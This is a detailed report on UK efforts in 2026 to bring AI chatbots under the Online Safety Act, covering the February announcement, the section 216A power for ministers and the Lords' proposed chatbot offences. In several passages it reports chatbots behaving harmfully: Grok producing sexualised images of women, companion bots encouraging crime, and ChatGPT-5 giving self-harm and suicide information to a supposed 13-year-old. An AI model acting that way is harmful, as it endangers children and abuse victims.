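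The law firm Winston Taylor identifies a similar difficulty in the definition of illegal content. Many crimes require a particular state of mind, such as an intention to cause harm, and the Act does not say whose state of mind counts when a chatbot produces the words. The Act does say that a bot's output can amount to an offence, but the firm points out that this covers the conduct and leaves intention unresolved.

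The UK government's own case for the new power partly supports Rei-Anderson. The government told Parliament that chatbots work differently from social networks and traditional search engines, and that ministers needed to be able to write more tailored duties for them. If the exclusion were only a technicality, applying the existing duties to the missing services would be enough. Calling it a "loophole" fairly describes why a particular app escapes the Act, but doesn't explain why the Act fits chatbots so badly.

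### How large the gap was

How many chatbots the Act left out depends on whether one counts popular services, all services, or what chatbots produce. DSIT's claim about the chatbots children use most is plausible because the leading assistants can search the web, but the department did not publish a list or a percentage. The law firm RPC concluded in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) that "many" standalone chatbots would fall outside the Act. Both claims can be true if the Act covers a few popular assistants but not a large number of smaller apps.

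Most people who use chatbots probably use ones that the Act covers at least in part. ChatGPT alone received 1.8 billion visits from the UK in the first eight months of 2025, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search*. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults use them as well, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship. This use for companionship makes the smaller apps harder to dismiss, because a companion bot with no search or sharing features is the clearest case of a chatbot outside the Act.

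Counting services also understates the gap, because a service can be within the Act while some of its content is not. DSIT wrote that chatbots within the Act must take action on illegal content and on content harmful to children, such as instructions for eating disorders. According to Ofcom, this applies only to material that users share or encounter through a search. If a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT how to starve herself, OpenAI's duties cover harmful pages that the search function finds, but they do not seem to cover a diet plan that the model writes without searching.

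The gap therefore included the basic function of almost every chatbot, which is to write an answer for one person. There seems to be no public figure for how many of those answers involve a search, so the share the Act covered is unknown. If new rules only added the apps that were wholly excluded, the answers ChatGPT writes without a search would remain outside the Act.

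## The announcement of 15–16 February 2026

The government announced its plan to close the gap as part of a larger package on children's online safety. It published a press release on Sunday 15 February, and Starmer presented the package the next day to parents and schoolchildren at a church in Putney, south-west London. Kendall and the mayor of London went with him, according to ChiswickW4's *Prime Minister Comes to Putney to Announce Online Safety Plans* (2026). Starmer's remarks there are recorded mainly in news reports, so the press release and its notes are the most reliable guide to what the government committed to.

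### What the package contained

Ministers promised three changes to the law, and planned to add them to two bills that Parliament was already considering:

- an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill on chatbots and illegal content;
- new powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, so that ministers could act quickly on a coming consultation about children's lives online;
- another amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, to preserve a child's online data after the child's death.

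The consultation was due to open in March, on subjects including a minimum age for social media, infinite scrolling, and children's use of chatbots and of VPNs, which can hide a user's location and help them get round age checks. Such limits might otherwise need a new Act of Parliament, which can take years. With the powers in place, ministers expected to need only months. The notes to *PM* contain a promise that MPs would vote on any such measures on the floor of the House of Commons, but no similar promise about the chatbot rules.

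The third change would require platforms to keep data on a dead child's online activity unless that activity was clearly irrelevant to the death. It came from a campaign for "Jools' Law", which Ellen Roome started because she could not access records of her 14-year-old son Jools's online activity after he died (Nation.Cymru, *No online platform gets ‘free pass’ when it comes to child safety*, 2026).

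Adding to existing bills was quick, but MPs had finished their detailed work on the Crime and Policing Bill before the government proposed anything about chatbots. The bill had passed the Commons the previous summer and had reached the report stage in the Lords, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*.

### The promise and its notes

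In the main text of the release, the government promised to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties" or face the consequences of breaking the law. The notes at the end describe a weaker measure, an amendment "to allow the government to require chatbots not currently in scope" of the Act to protect their users from illegal content.

The main text describes a duty, but the notes describe a power for ministers to create one. If Parliament had written the duty into the Act, xAI would have had to assess the risks of Grok's own app once the new provision took effect, and Ofcom could have investigated if xAI did not. Under a power, xAI has nothing new to do until ministers make regulations. Ministers propose the details of those regulations, and can delay them, apply them to fewer services than they first suggested or never make them.

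The two passages also differ on which chatbots the rules would cover. The promise covers "all" providers, while the amendment in the notes covers only chatbots outside the Act, which might leave out the answers ChatGPT writes without searching. Kendall appeared to want broader coverage, telling Times Radio that "any illegal content shared by AI chatbots, for anyone, adults too, will be stopped", according to The Independent's *Starmer pledges to act in ‘months not years’ to protect children* (2026). The newspaper also reported that the government intended the duties to cover one-to-one conversations with chatbots, which would include ChatGPT's. Kendall's "will be stopped" overstated the duties, which require proportionate systems rather than perfect ones.

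A less obvious difference is whom the rules would protect. The notes refer only to protecting a chatbot's users from illegal content. In the Grok case, the user was the person who asked for the image, and the victim was usually a woman who may never have used Grok. A rule that only protected users from what they saw would miss much of the abuse that led to the announcement. Social networks' duties already cover this kind of criminal use. The notes are a summary for journalists, not a draft law, so their exact wording is weak evidence of what the rules would cover, and the power Parliament passed in April does extend to criminal use.

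Ministers had a good reason to ask for a power. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that simply adding chatbots to the Act might not be straightforward, because its rules were designed for social media and search, and that chatbots would probably need tailored rules. Writing those properly in the last weeks of a bill would have been difficult, and the power gave the government more time.

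Both the chatbot rules and the children's measures depended on later decisions, but Starmer made this clear only for the children's measures. In *Giving children the space to grow*, a post on his Substack newsletter, he wrote that he would be "going to Parliament for new government powers" to act on the consultation. In the same post he wrote that the government was tightening existing laws to ensure that chatbot providers were "firmly in scope". A reader would reasonably have concluded that the government had already settled the chatbot rules.

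Starmer also spoke as if the work were further along than it was. He said in the release, "Today we are closing loopholes," but the government was only preparing to put its amendment before Parliament. In Putney he said of his plans to act within months, "We've taken the powers", but neither bill became law until the end of April, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. In the release, the government promised to "move fast" but gave no date for when the duties would bind chatbot providers.

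### How news reports presented it

Most early coverage followed the main text. CNN's *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK* (2026) reported that the amendment itself "will require AI chatbot providers to comply" with duties under the Act. Bloomberg's *UK's Starmer wants AI chatbots to follow online safety rules* likewise reported that Britain "will make" all providers take responsibility for preventing illegal content. Neither report mentioned that the amendment would leave the next step to ministers.

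Some reports also described the promise too broadly. AFP's *UK targets AI chatbots in crackdown after Grok outcry* (2026) and DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) both said that providers would have to prevent "illegal or harmful content", but the promised duties covered only illegal content.

Booth (2026) wrote in the Guardian report *UK* that the change "could happen within weeks", although people had known about the loophole for more than two years. This was optimistic, because Parliament passed the power about ten weeks later but not the duties themselves.

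Specialists were more careful. Pinsent Masons quoted the wording of the notes, and the Financial Times, as quoted by Rei-Anderson, reported that the government would "seek powers" to bring chatbots clearly within the Act. On the evening of the speech, Figueiredo and Hersey (2026) wrote in *Tech platforms must wait for detail* that it was still unclear when the changes would affect companies or how many of the proposals would go ahead. Anyone who read to the end of the release could find this information, but the main fault lay with the government for putting a much stronger claim at the top.

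### The case for covering every chatbot

One of Starmer and Kendall's three main arguments was that every company should face the same rules. Starmer told his audience in Putney that the government had acted on Grok, but "we've got to do it with all AI bots", AFP reported. The argument is persuasive where two services do the same thing, because it makes little sense for the law to treat the same illegal image differently depending on whether Grok makes it on X or in its own app. But ministers could cover every chatbot and still vary what each provider has to do, since the Act already gives search engines lighter duties than social networks.

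They also argued that the law had not kept up with technology. Starmer gave this as the reason for acting on chatbots, saying "The technology moves on so quickly that the legislation struggles to keep up", according to CNN. Kendall called the time it took to pass the Act "really frustrating" and suggested that Parliament should start to treat online safety like tax, which gets a Finance Bill after each budget.

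This argument supports a flexible power better than the direct duty the release seemed to promise, because regulations are easier to update than an Act if chatbots keep changing. But MPs would have less control over the rules. They can debate a Finance Bill, which Kendall used as her comparison, and amend it line by line, but they can normally only accept or reject regulations as a whole.

The argument is only partly convincing as an explanation of the gap. ChatGPT predates the Act, and Ofcom's letter on chatbots dates from 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the Act "already out of date" and said it failed to deal adequately with generative AI. By February 2026, the delay was due as much to slow government decisions as to fast progress in AI.

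Starmer also argued that the Grok episode had shown that pressure works. "We won that battle in relation to Grok," he said. Eaton (2026), in *Starmer’s war with Big Tech*, a New Statesman column, agreed that Musk had "blinked first" and saw the episode as a reminder of states' power over technology companies. The victory was incomplete, since Grok's own app could still make the images.

Grok is also an unusual test of political pressure because its account posted the images publicly, which gave journalists and ministers evidence within days. When a companion bot encourages a user to commit a crime, it does so in a private conversation, so the public and ministers may never learn of it, and ministers then can't threaten the company. A duty to assess risks in advance would therefore be most useful for services that public pressure is least likely to affect, which is a stronger reason for new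 rules than the one Starmer gave.

### The political setting

The promise on chatbots came after months of questions from MPs. In late 2025 a minister told the Commons that Kendall had commissioned work on possible gaps in the law, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. On 3 December Kendall told the science committee that chatbots might need new legislation, Hersey reported in *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers* (2025). She was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with them, according to CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025). At that stage her immediate demand was that Ofcom use its existing powers, UKTN's *Tech Secretary demands action to protect children from AI chatbots* (2025) reported.

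Images generated by Grok made the matter urgent. When Kendall spoke to the Commons about them on 12 January, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked her to accept the committee's recommendations and close the gaps on generative AI. Hansard's *Social Media* (2026) records Kendall's reply that her officials had found gaps and that she wanted to close them, "including by legislating, if that is necessary". In the same debate, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, pointed out that many other AI services were enabling similar abuse. Two days later, MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026) reported that Onwurah had also warned that the government's planned ban on nudification apps might miss general tools such as Grok.

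The government's public position then changed quickly. Narayan gave the written answer about "exploring" the issue, republished by Parallel Parliament, on 23 January. Ofcom published its statement on the limits of its powers over Grok on 3 February. Hersey (2026), in *Lawmakers call on UK tech minister to introduce AI legislation*, reported on 4 February that Anneliese Dodds, a senior Labour MP, had since led 48 parliamentarians from several parties in writing to Kendall to ask for AI legislation. The government announced its plan eleven days later. Ofcom's statement probably mattered a great deal, because ministers could no longer answer such demands by telling the regulator to use its existing powers.

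Ministers put chatbots into a package about children because of a larger argument about social media. Australia had banned under-16s from social media, and many British politicians wanted to do the same. On 19 January the government announced a consultation on the idea. Two days later it lost a Lords vote on an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would impose a ban, according to *Proposals to ban social media for children* (Woodhouse, 2026). The amendment came from Lord Nash, a Conservative former minister. The bill still had to return to the Commons, where 61 Labour MPs had signed a letter urging Starmer to protect young people from "addictive" platforms. Eaton cited polling in which 75% of the public, and 81% of Reform UK's voters, supported raising the minimum age.

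Starmer had been sceptical of a social media ban for under-16s and had worried that it could push children on to less regulated sites, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer open to social media ban for under-16s*, but in January he told Labour MPs that he would consider every option. In Putney he still called a ban only "a possibility", as GMX's *Keir Starmer claims that social media ban for UK under-16s isn't certain* (2026) reported. The new powers let him offer MPs quick action later without yet deciding on a ban.

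Starmer's opponents attacked him on this point. Lord Nash welcomed the change on children's data but called the consultation "delay dressed up as process". Laura Trott, the Conservatives' education spokeswoman, called the announcement "more smoke and mirrors". Munira Wilson, her Liberal Democrat counterpart, said Starmer wanted to buy time with his own MPs and would limit Parliament's oversight. None of the three criticised the chatbot plan in the remarks Nation.Cymru published.

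## The power to amend the Act in the Crime and Policing Act 2026

Ministers published the wording of their chatbot amendment on 2 March 2026, two weeks after the announcement. The power it proposed covered far more than the chatbots Starmer had talked about.

### From tabling to Royal Assent

The ministers handling the Crime and Policing Bill in the Lords explained the amendment to their Conservative opposite number on the day they tabled it, in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). They wrote that work with Ofcom had shown that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI. They argued that leaving the details to regulations would let the government consult fully and then move quickly.

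The bill had already left the Commons, so MPs could consider the clause only when the bill came back with the Lords' changes. MPs have little influence at that stage, as *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* (England and Fox, 2026) explains in a briefing for the Hansard Society, which researches how Parliament works. Once the time allotted for debate runs out, MPs can vote only on changes that a minister has moved, so proposals from backbenchers and opposition parties usually fall.

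Peers debated the government's clause, numbered 429B, on 18 March, alongside Baroness Kidron's rival plan for new criminal offences. The clause contains one of the widest powers in the bill. Peers approved it by 83 votes to 64, with Labour peers casting 81 of the 83 votes in favour, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). More than 400 peers had voted in each of three divisions earlier that day, about three times as many as voted on the clause, according to Hansard's *Report (6th Day)* (2026).

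The two Houses still disagreed about chatbots on 16 April. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, the minister asked peers to accept an "amendment in lieu", a government alternative to the Lords' own wording, and said it would strengthen Parliament's ability to scrutinise delivery. Section 249, the duty to report on progress, may have come from this amendment.

The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force the same day and inserted the new power into the Online Safety Act as section 216A. Only the power is in force, though. The law firm Osborne Clarke wrote in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) that the new Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

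### What section 216A lets ministers do

Section 216A lets the Secretary of State amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act, as long as the change is for, or connected with, one of two purposes:

- reducing the risks of harm to individuals in the UK from illegal AI-generated content;
- reducing the risks of harm to them from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

The government's letter and memorandum on the clause both refer to harm to UK users, but the wording Parliament passed refers to "individuals", so it also protects people who have never used the service. This settles the doubt left by the notes to the February press release.

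An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service can do so or little of its content is AI-generated. The definition clearly covers companion bots and Grok's app. It would also cover a search engine that writes AI summaries, a social network with an image generator, or a shop's website with an AI assistant that answers customers' questions.

The definition doesn't depend on whether the Act already covers the service. Ministers could therefore use the power to regulate the answers that ChatGPT writes without searching, which appear to be outside OpenAI's current duties, but they have not clearly said that they will. In a written answer on 5 June, republished by Parallel Parliament, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said the government was using the power to bring "unregulated AI chatbots" within the illegal content duties. If the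 regulations covered only those chatbots, the answers ChatGPT writes without searching would stay outside the duties.

Baroness Kidron told peers that officials had already described the definition to her as deliberately wide and said they intended to narrow it in the regulations. She said the officials could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

Ministers can give AI services the illegal content duties of user-to-user services or those of search services, together with the linked duties on reporting, complaints, free expression, privacy and record-keeping. They can also write new duties that are "corresponding or similar" to either set. The choice could have large effects, because only the user-to-user duties require a provider to consider how people might use its service to commit crimes. If ministers copied the search duties, the provider of an image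 generator might have to limit what its users saw but not to assess whether they were using it for blackmail.

Ministers can also make the duties stricter than those of social networks, which have to act in advance only against priority illegal content. Section 216A allows preventive duties for all illegal AI-generated content. This is sensible for chatbots, because by the time anyone reports an illegal answer, the user has already read it. However, when the concern is what people do with an AI service rather than the content it generates, the power covers only priority offences.

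The section then lists other parts of the Act that ministers may extend to AI services:

- the duties of the largest platforms to tackle fraudulent advertising, whether or not AI made the adverts;
- the requirement to report child sexual abuse content to the National Crime Agency;
- the fees that regulated companies pay towards Ofcom's costs;
- Ofcom's powers to demand information, impose fines, and write guidance and codes of practice;
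- Ofcom's power to issue notices requiring companies to deal with terrorism and child sexual abuse content.

Ministers can exempt particular kinds of AI service, set different rules for different tools, and set thresholds for extra duties, based on size or other criteria. A small company's customer-service bot could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a general assistant with millions of users, despite the February promise to cover all providers.

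Most of the best-known chatbots come from American companies, so regulations that covered only British providers would achieve little. Ministers may include services based abroad, but must then test whether a service has links with the UK, using tests equivalent to those already in the Act. The UK government's memorandum describes only the test based on the risk of harm, but section 216A also requires one based on UK users and target markets.

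### What the power does not cover

Section 234, which defines harm as physical or psychological harm, is the only section of the Online Safety Act that ministers are expressly barred from changing. They therefore can't widen the power by redefining "harm" to include, say, damage to public debate.

Both purposes concern crime, so ministers cannot use section 216A to regulate a chatbot's legal but harmful advice about dieting, or design features that make a lonely teenager dependent on the chatbot. Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbench peer, said his biggest concern about the clause was that it omitted content harmful to children. A separate Act gave ministers powers over children's access to online services.

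Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University who advises the Online Safety Act Network, traced this problem to the choice of bill. She told Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, that a chatbot rule had to concern illegal activity to fit into a crime bill, although chatbots also raise mental health and addiction problems. "So you end up with a partial solution," she said. Her criticism is convincing because the clause's scope matches the subject of the bill more closely than the range of harms chatbots cause.

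Regulations must also go through the draft affirmative procedure, which means that both Houses have to approve a draft before ministers can make them.

### The government's reasons

The memorandum gives three main reasons for using regulations: speed, the need for tailored rules and a lack of evidence. The government wanted to be able to act after consulting, without "waiting for another suitable bill". This is an advantage because time in Parliament is limited and many departments compete for it.

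The advantage is smaller than it sounds, however. England and Fox point out that a short bill on a single subject can pass within weeks, or days if necessary. They were writing about the parallel power over children's internet access, but the point applies equally here. Parliament was due to start a new session on 13 May, two weeks after the power became law, so ministers could have announced a bill on AI services then. Seven months after Royal Assent, ministers do not seem to have published draft regulations, which suggests that working out the policy has taken longer than passing a short bill would have.

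Even if ministers made regulations quickly, the duties might not start working quickly, because Ofcom would probably have to prepare guidance or codes for AI services, as it did for social networks. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), a post on an internet law blog, argues that a system requiring a regulator to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years. Ofcom has told a Lords committee that it must consult, gather robust evidence, consider human rights law and hear from companies before it decides. Section 216A does not itself remove any of these steps, but ministers could use it to change some of them for AI services.

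The argument for tailoring supports new rules more strongly than it supports letting ministers write them. As Colville reminded peers, Parliament spent a lot of time defining "search service" and "user-to-user service" in the original Act. England and Fox ask why similar duties on AI companies deserve less attention. The government's best answer is that regulations are easier to update, but this justifies a power to adjust the rules, not necessarily one to decide their whole content.

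The government acknowledged that it could not put detailed duties in the bill because it had not finished consulting and did not yet know which measures would work. That was a good reason not to guess at the duties in March, but it was also a reason to wait before legislating. England and Fox quote the government's own guide for officials, which warns that "insufficient time for proper policy development" alone is unlikely to justify a delegated power.

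Two weeks after Starmer's promise, the government also told Parliament in the memorandum that ministers would make regulations after consulting "if the evidence supports this course of action". The February press release had left out this condition.

### Whether the power is too broad

The government called the power "appropriately constrained and predictable" because the section describes duties that match or resemble those already in the Act. That is a better description of ministers' intentions than of the text, because the phrase "the provision that may be made by regulations includes" introduces most of the list. England and Fox note that such wording does not limit a power to the items that follow. The legal test is still the broad wording at the start of the section.

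The first purpose concerns illegal AI-generated content wherever it appears, not only on AI services. Ministers could therefore also change the duties of a social network that offers no AI tools but carries AI-made pictures its users have posted. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked ministers to rule out altering the legal position of non-AI services, but the enacted section contains no such limit.

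Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, gave a more serious warning in *Round 2* (2026), that the power was wide enough to let ministers create new criminal offences. He wrote the note the day after ministers tabled the clause. He did not think such powers were necessarily wrong, given the pace of technological change, but he suggested an amendment to exclude new offences. England and Fox added that the offences could target users as well as companies. Parliament passed the section without the exclusion Hall suggested.

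There is a reasonable argument that the power does not allow ministers to create offences. In the same set of amendments, the government proposed a register of people who have committed child cruelty offences, and according to the memorandum, the clauses for it expressly allowed regulations to create offences. Section 216A has no such wording, so a court might conclude that Parliament did not intend it to allow this. But the Online Safety Act already contains offences, including some for managers whose companies fail to answer Ofcom's demands for information. If ministers extended Ofcom's information powers to AI services, they could probably extend those offences as well. An explicit exclusion would have made the limits of the power clear.

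Lord Davies of Gower, the Conservative to whom ministers had addressed their letter, called the clause "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers". He warned that a future Reform UK government could use it to remove all regulation of AI. The section lets ministers take AI services out of the Act's definitions and exempt them from new duties. But regulations must have the purpose of reducing risk, so a plain repeal would be hard to defend in court. A government that opposed regulation could more easily grant very broad exemptions or make no regulations.

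Davies also said it was almost unprecedented to let a minister amend an entire Act. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, told Yan that the approach was not dramatically new, because ministers could already add to the offences covered by the Online Safety Act through regulations. The Act did contain such powers, but adding an offence to a list is a much smaller step than rewriting the duties themselves. In April, the government proposed another such power in the same bill, section 217A, on online pornography.

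Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative peer who directs the Free Speech Union, opposed the clause because he thought it might restrict lawful speech. He feared that ministers would make companies suppress "grossly offensive" material and scan people's conversations with chatbots on their own devices. The clause partly supports his concern about scanning, because it lets ministers extend Ofcom's notices on terrorism and child sexual abuse content to AI services. His case is weaker on offensive material, because the Act counts non-priority offences only when the victim or intended victim is an individual. A tasteless joke aimed at nobody might therefore not be covered.

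Young also objected that the clause sets aside section 59(14)(a) of the Online Safety Act, which limits illegal content on a user-to-user service to content from users. He thought that removing this limit would give ministers enormous scope to enlarge the meaning of illegal content. The new section has to remove it, because otherwise a picture that a chatbot made for one person would still fall outside the definition. Even then, the picture counts as illegal content only if it amounts to a criminal offence. His criticism applies better to the part of section 216A that lets ministers amend any of the Act's definitions except those in section 234.

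Parliament also left the meaning of AI largely to ministers. The section defines "AI" only as short for artificial intelligence, and lets regulations define "AI-generated". Colville contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which defines an AI system by its autonomy and by how it infers outputs from its inputs. A loose definition helps ministers keep up with new products, but a company cannot tell from the Act whether a spelling corrector or photo filter might one day be covered.

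Not every outside expert objected. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, told Yan that governments should never hand out such powers lightly, but that these were tied to specific harms and weren't "necessarily a blank cheque". That seems fair given the text, which lets ministers amend the Act only for the two purposes but leaves almost every important choice within those purposes to them.

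### Whether Parliament can control its use

Kidron told the House that Parliament would have no oversight of the regulations and that one person in one department would have "absolute power". This was an exaggeration, because both Houses must approve every set of regulations under section 216A. Lord Hanson reminded peers that they could reject them, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. But Parliament very rarely rejects regulations, and a peer who supported most of a draft would still have to accept or reject the whole draft.

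Hall asked whether Parliament would have enough time and independent information to judge the regulations, or would have to rely on briefings from the government and lobbyists. Ofcom knows the subject best, but he doubted it would publicly analyse the arguments for and against a draft, because it sees its job as carrying out rules rather than proposing them. Lord Russell of Liverpool, who had sat on the Lords committee that examines regulations, called the quality of many of them "lamentable". He said departments often sent them to Parliament with no impact assessment.

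According to Parallel Parliament's record, Clement-Jones wanted the equivalent of a "super-affirmative" procedure for major decisions. Under such procedures, ministers usually publish a draft and must consider comments from Parliament before presenting a final version. Parliament kept the ordinary draft affirmative procedure. Clement-Jones also asked for commitments to make companies share technical documentation with Ofcom and to settle the problem of proving intent when a chatbot produces illegal content. Section 216A would allow ministers to do both, and specifically lets them amend the Act's provisions on bots, but it doesn't require them to do either.

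Section 216A does not require ministers to consult anyone before making regulations. For the child cruelty register, by contrast, the government proposed a legal duty to consult the National Police Chiefs' Council first. A similar duty to consult Ofcom, child-protection groups and AI companies would have been easy to add to section 216A, and it would not have slowed the government down, because ministers had already promised to consult.

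The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, the Lords committee that specialises in such powers, seems to have had little chance to influence the vote. Its *33rd Report* (2025) and *41st Report* (2025) concern the bill, but they date from September and December, before the clause existed. Hansard lists no later report from the committee among the papers for the debate on 18 March. England and Fox rely on the committee's general standards, under which ministers should receive a Henry VIII power only with a clear and compelling justification for its breadth.

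The courts provide another check. Regulations may be easier for ministers to make than an Act of Parliament, but courts can strike them down if they go beyond the power Parliament gave or breach human rights. Courts cannot strike down an Act, so an AI company could challenge rules made under section 216A on grounds that would not be available if the same rules were in an Act. England and Fox warn that even the threat of such a case can delay the rules.

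England and Fox suggest a system in which a committee of MPs would take evidence on important regulations and the Commons could make its approval conditional on specified changes. Parliament would keep the flexibility but give up less control. Section 216A does not include this system, so how carefully MPs and peers can scrutinise the chatbot rules will depend largely on how early ministers publish them.

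### The deadline of 31 December 2026

Section 249 requires the Secretary of State to lay a report before Parliament by 31 December 2026 on progress towards making the regulations. Ministers do not have to report if they lay draft regulations before that date, but a draft laid on 31 December itself would not remove the duty.

This obligation is weak because it sets no deadline for the regulations, requires no timetable and does not specify what the report must contain. A short statement that the government was still consulting might satisfy it. Parliament was much firmer about children's access to online services. Osborne Clarke explains that the Act passed on the same day says ministers "must" use its power to regulate this access, and gives them three months to report with a proposed timeline and 12 months to lay regulations.

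The prime minister has also changed since the promise. Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UK Will Have Its Seventh Prime Minister in a Decade*, 2026), and King Charles appointed Andy Burnham as his successor on 20 July (Knox, *Andy Burnham appointed Britain's new prime minister*, 2026). Burnham was still in office as of 24 October (Petrov, *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026*, Rio Times, 2026).

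Responsibility for online safety also moved. Kendall's technology department, DSIT, announced the plan and was still answering questions about it in June. By 8 September, Lisa Nandy was speaking for the government on online safety as Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and by November Ian Murray was the minister for online safety in her department. Section 216A does not need to change because it gives the power to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department.

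The government's priorities may have changed, however. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (2026), the new secretary of state promised a bill to make large technology companies build protections for children into their devices. She also promised to require apps used by children to stop them seeing or sharing nude images. Her opening statement did not mention the chatbot regulations. Although she too stressed urgency, she chose a bill for the device rules, which weakens the earlier claim that acting quickly on AI required a delegated power.

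As of 5 December 2026, the government does not seem to have published draft regulations, the progress report or a consultation specifically on how to use section 216A. Narayan's answer of 5 June appears to be the government's latest clear statement about using the power, and it gave no date for doing so. Woodhouse's October briefing for MPs and Murray's statement of 16 November both still described the Act's duties as applying to user-to-user and search services.

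If ministers lay a draft before the deadline, both Houses must still approve it, which England and Fox say typically takes weeks. New duties are therefore very unlikely to bind any chatbot provider before 2027. If ministers lay only a progress report, Parliament will not have set them another deadline.

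## Criminal offences for AI tools and the Lords' chatbot amendment

Baroness Kidron and her allies in the Lords wanted Parliament to make supplying a dangerous chatbot a crime. On 18 March 2026, peers voted to add such offences to the Crime and Policing Bill and also approved the bill's power for the government to amend the Online Safety Act. MPs removed the offences nearly four weeks later, and the Lords accepted this by six votes. The offences that did become law concern tools made or adapted to produce sexual images of children or fake intimate images, and probably do not cover a general chatbot such as Grok.

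### From risk assessments to offences

Kidron told peers on 16 October 2025 that she would use the bill to deal with chatbots that suggest or help with illegal activity. Her first detailed proposal was closer to regulation than to the offences that peers later passed. Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reproduces amendment 266, which she moved in committee on 27 November. The amendment would have required providers of online services, including generative AI, to assess how likely people were to use those services to create CSAM.

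Providers with duties under the Online Safety Act would have had to agree with Ofcom how to reduce any risk they found. Other providers would have had to agree steps with the National Crime Agency, and failing to do so would have been an offence. The agency could have imposed penalties up to the maximum Ofcom can impose under the Act.

Peers also raised chatbots when debating two Kidron amendments on illegal or harmful activity online. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that the Act already covered many chatbots and that Ofcom would prosecute only over regulatory matters where civil enforcement was not enough. When Viscount Colville pressed him about the companion app Replika, Hanson said he would take the comments back for consideration because other departments were responsible for some of the subject. Kidron answered that "not everything can be pushed to DSIT".

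She brought the risk assessment back on 2 March as amendment 209. During the debate, peers heard about an Interpol study, cited by UNICEF, in which at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit ones in the past year. The figure does not show how much of this abuse involved the general AI services that the amendment was meant to add. Peers rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament records.

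### Who would have been liable, and for what

The plan that peers passed on 18 March had six clauses, which UK Parliament printed in full when the bill returned from the Commons. Two of them would each have made it an offence to create, supply or otherwise make available a chatbot that produced certain content, and neither mentioned intention or knowledge. Failing to assess the risk of such content, or failing to deal with it, would also have been an offence.

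One clause concerned content that promotes terrorism or real-world violence or helps someone plan it, threatens national security, or encourages activity that endangers the public. The other covered anything that counts as illegal content under the Online Safety Act. Both applied whatever the user's age. For users under 18, the second clause went much further and added:

- content that the Act treats as harmful to children;
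- content from a chatbot that mimics a human in a way likely to mislead a child about what it is;
- content that harmfully or coercively keeps the child talking to the chatbot;
- content that is detrimental to equal treatment, or to privacy and the security of personal information.

A provider would therefore not have risked prosecution if its chatbot gave an adult lawful but dangerous advice about dieting, but might have if the chatbot gave the same advice to a 15-year-old. *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), by the law firm RPC, describes the offence for adult users too narrowly, as limited to terrorism, violence and threats to national security or public safety. This omits other illegal content, such as fraud and intimate image abuse.

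The maximum sentence was five years in prison, a fine, or both. If a company committed the offence, any director or manager who had consented to it or connived in it would also have been guilty. If the company already had duties under the Act, the offence would also have counted as a breach of those duties, and Ofcom could have asked a court to restrict or block the chatbot. This would not have applied to a companion bot wholly outside the Act, so enforcement there would have depended mostly on the criminal courts.

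There were defences for people investigating crime, for Ofcom's staff and for anyone testing whether a product complied with the law. An ordinary company would have relied on a fourth defence, which applied if it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users an accessible way to report bad content. This made the plan less severe, since a careful company would not have become a criminal because of one bad answer. But the company would have had the burden of proof, and a criminal court would have decided what was reasonable.

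The last clause gave individuals a right not to suffer serious harm from such content, and let them ask a court to order the provider to change its chatbot. Kidron had complained that families had nowhere to go for help, because Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person they can pursue. But the right belonged to the person who received the content, so a woman whose photograph somebody else had altered with Grok would have struggled to use it.

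The drafting was ambitious and in places poor. To manage risk "effectively", a provider would have had to make its chatbot refer health questions to the relevant NHS website and questions about a current UK election to the Electoral Commission. These may be good product rules, but it is odd to enforce them with an offence that carries five years in prison. Under another paragraph, a risk assessment for a companion bot would have been adequate only if it ensured that the bot used language suggesting that the relationship should exclude others. Kidron and her allies must have meant the opposite, because the next paragraph required the bot to encourage human contact. The mistake was easy to correct, and Kidron had offered to work with both sides of the House to perfect the text.

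### The evidence peers used

In committee, Colville described a test by the Online Safety Act Network, a group that campaigns on how the Act works. According to Parallel Parliament, the Network opened a ChatGPT-5 account posing as a 13-year-old. Within two minutes the chatbot was discussing eating disorders and self-injury, and within 40 minutes it had given information that could help someone attempt suicide.

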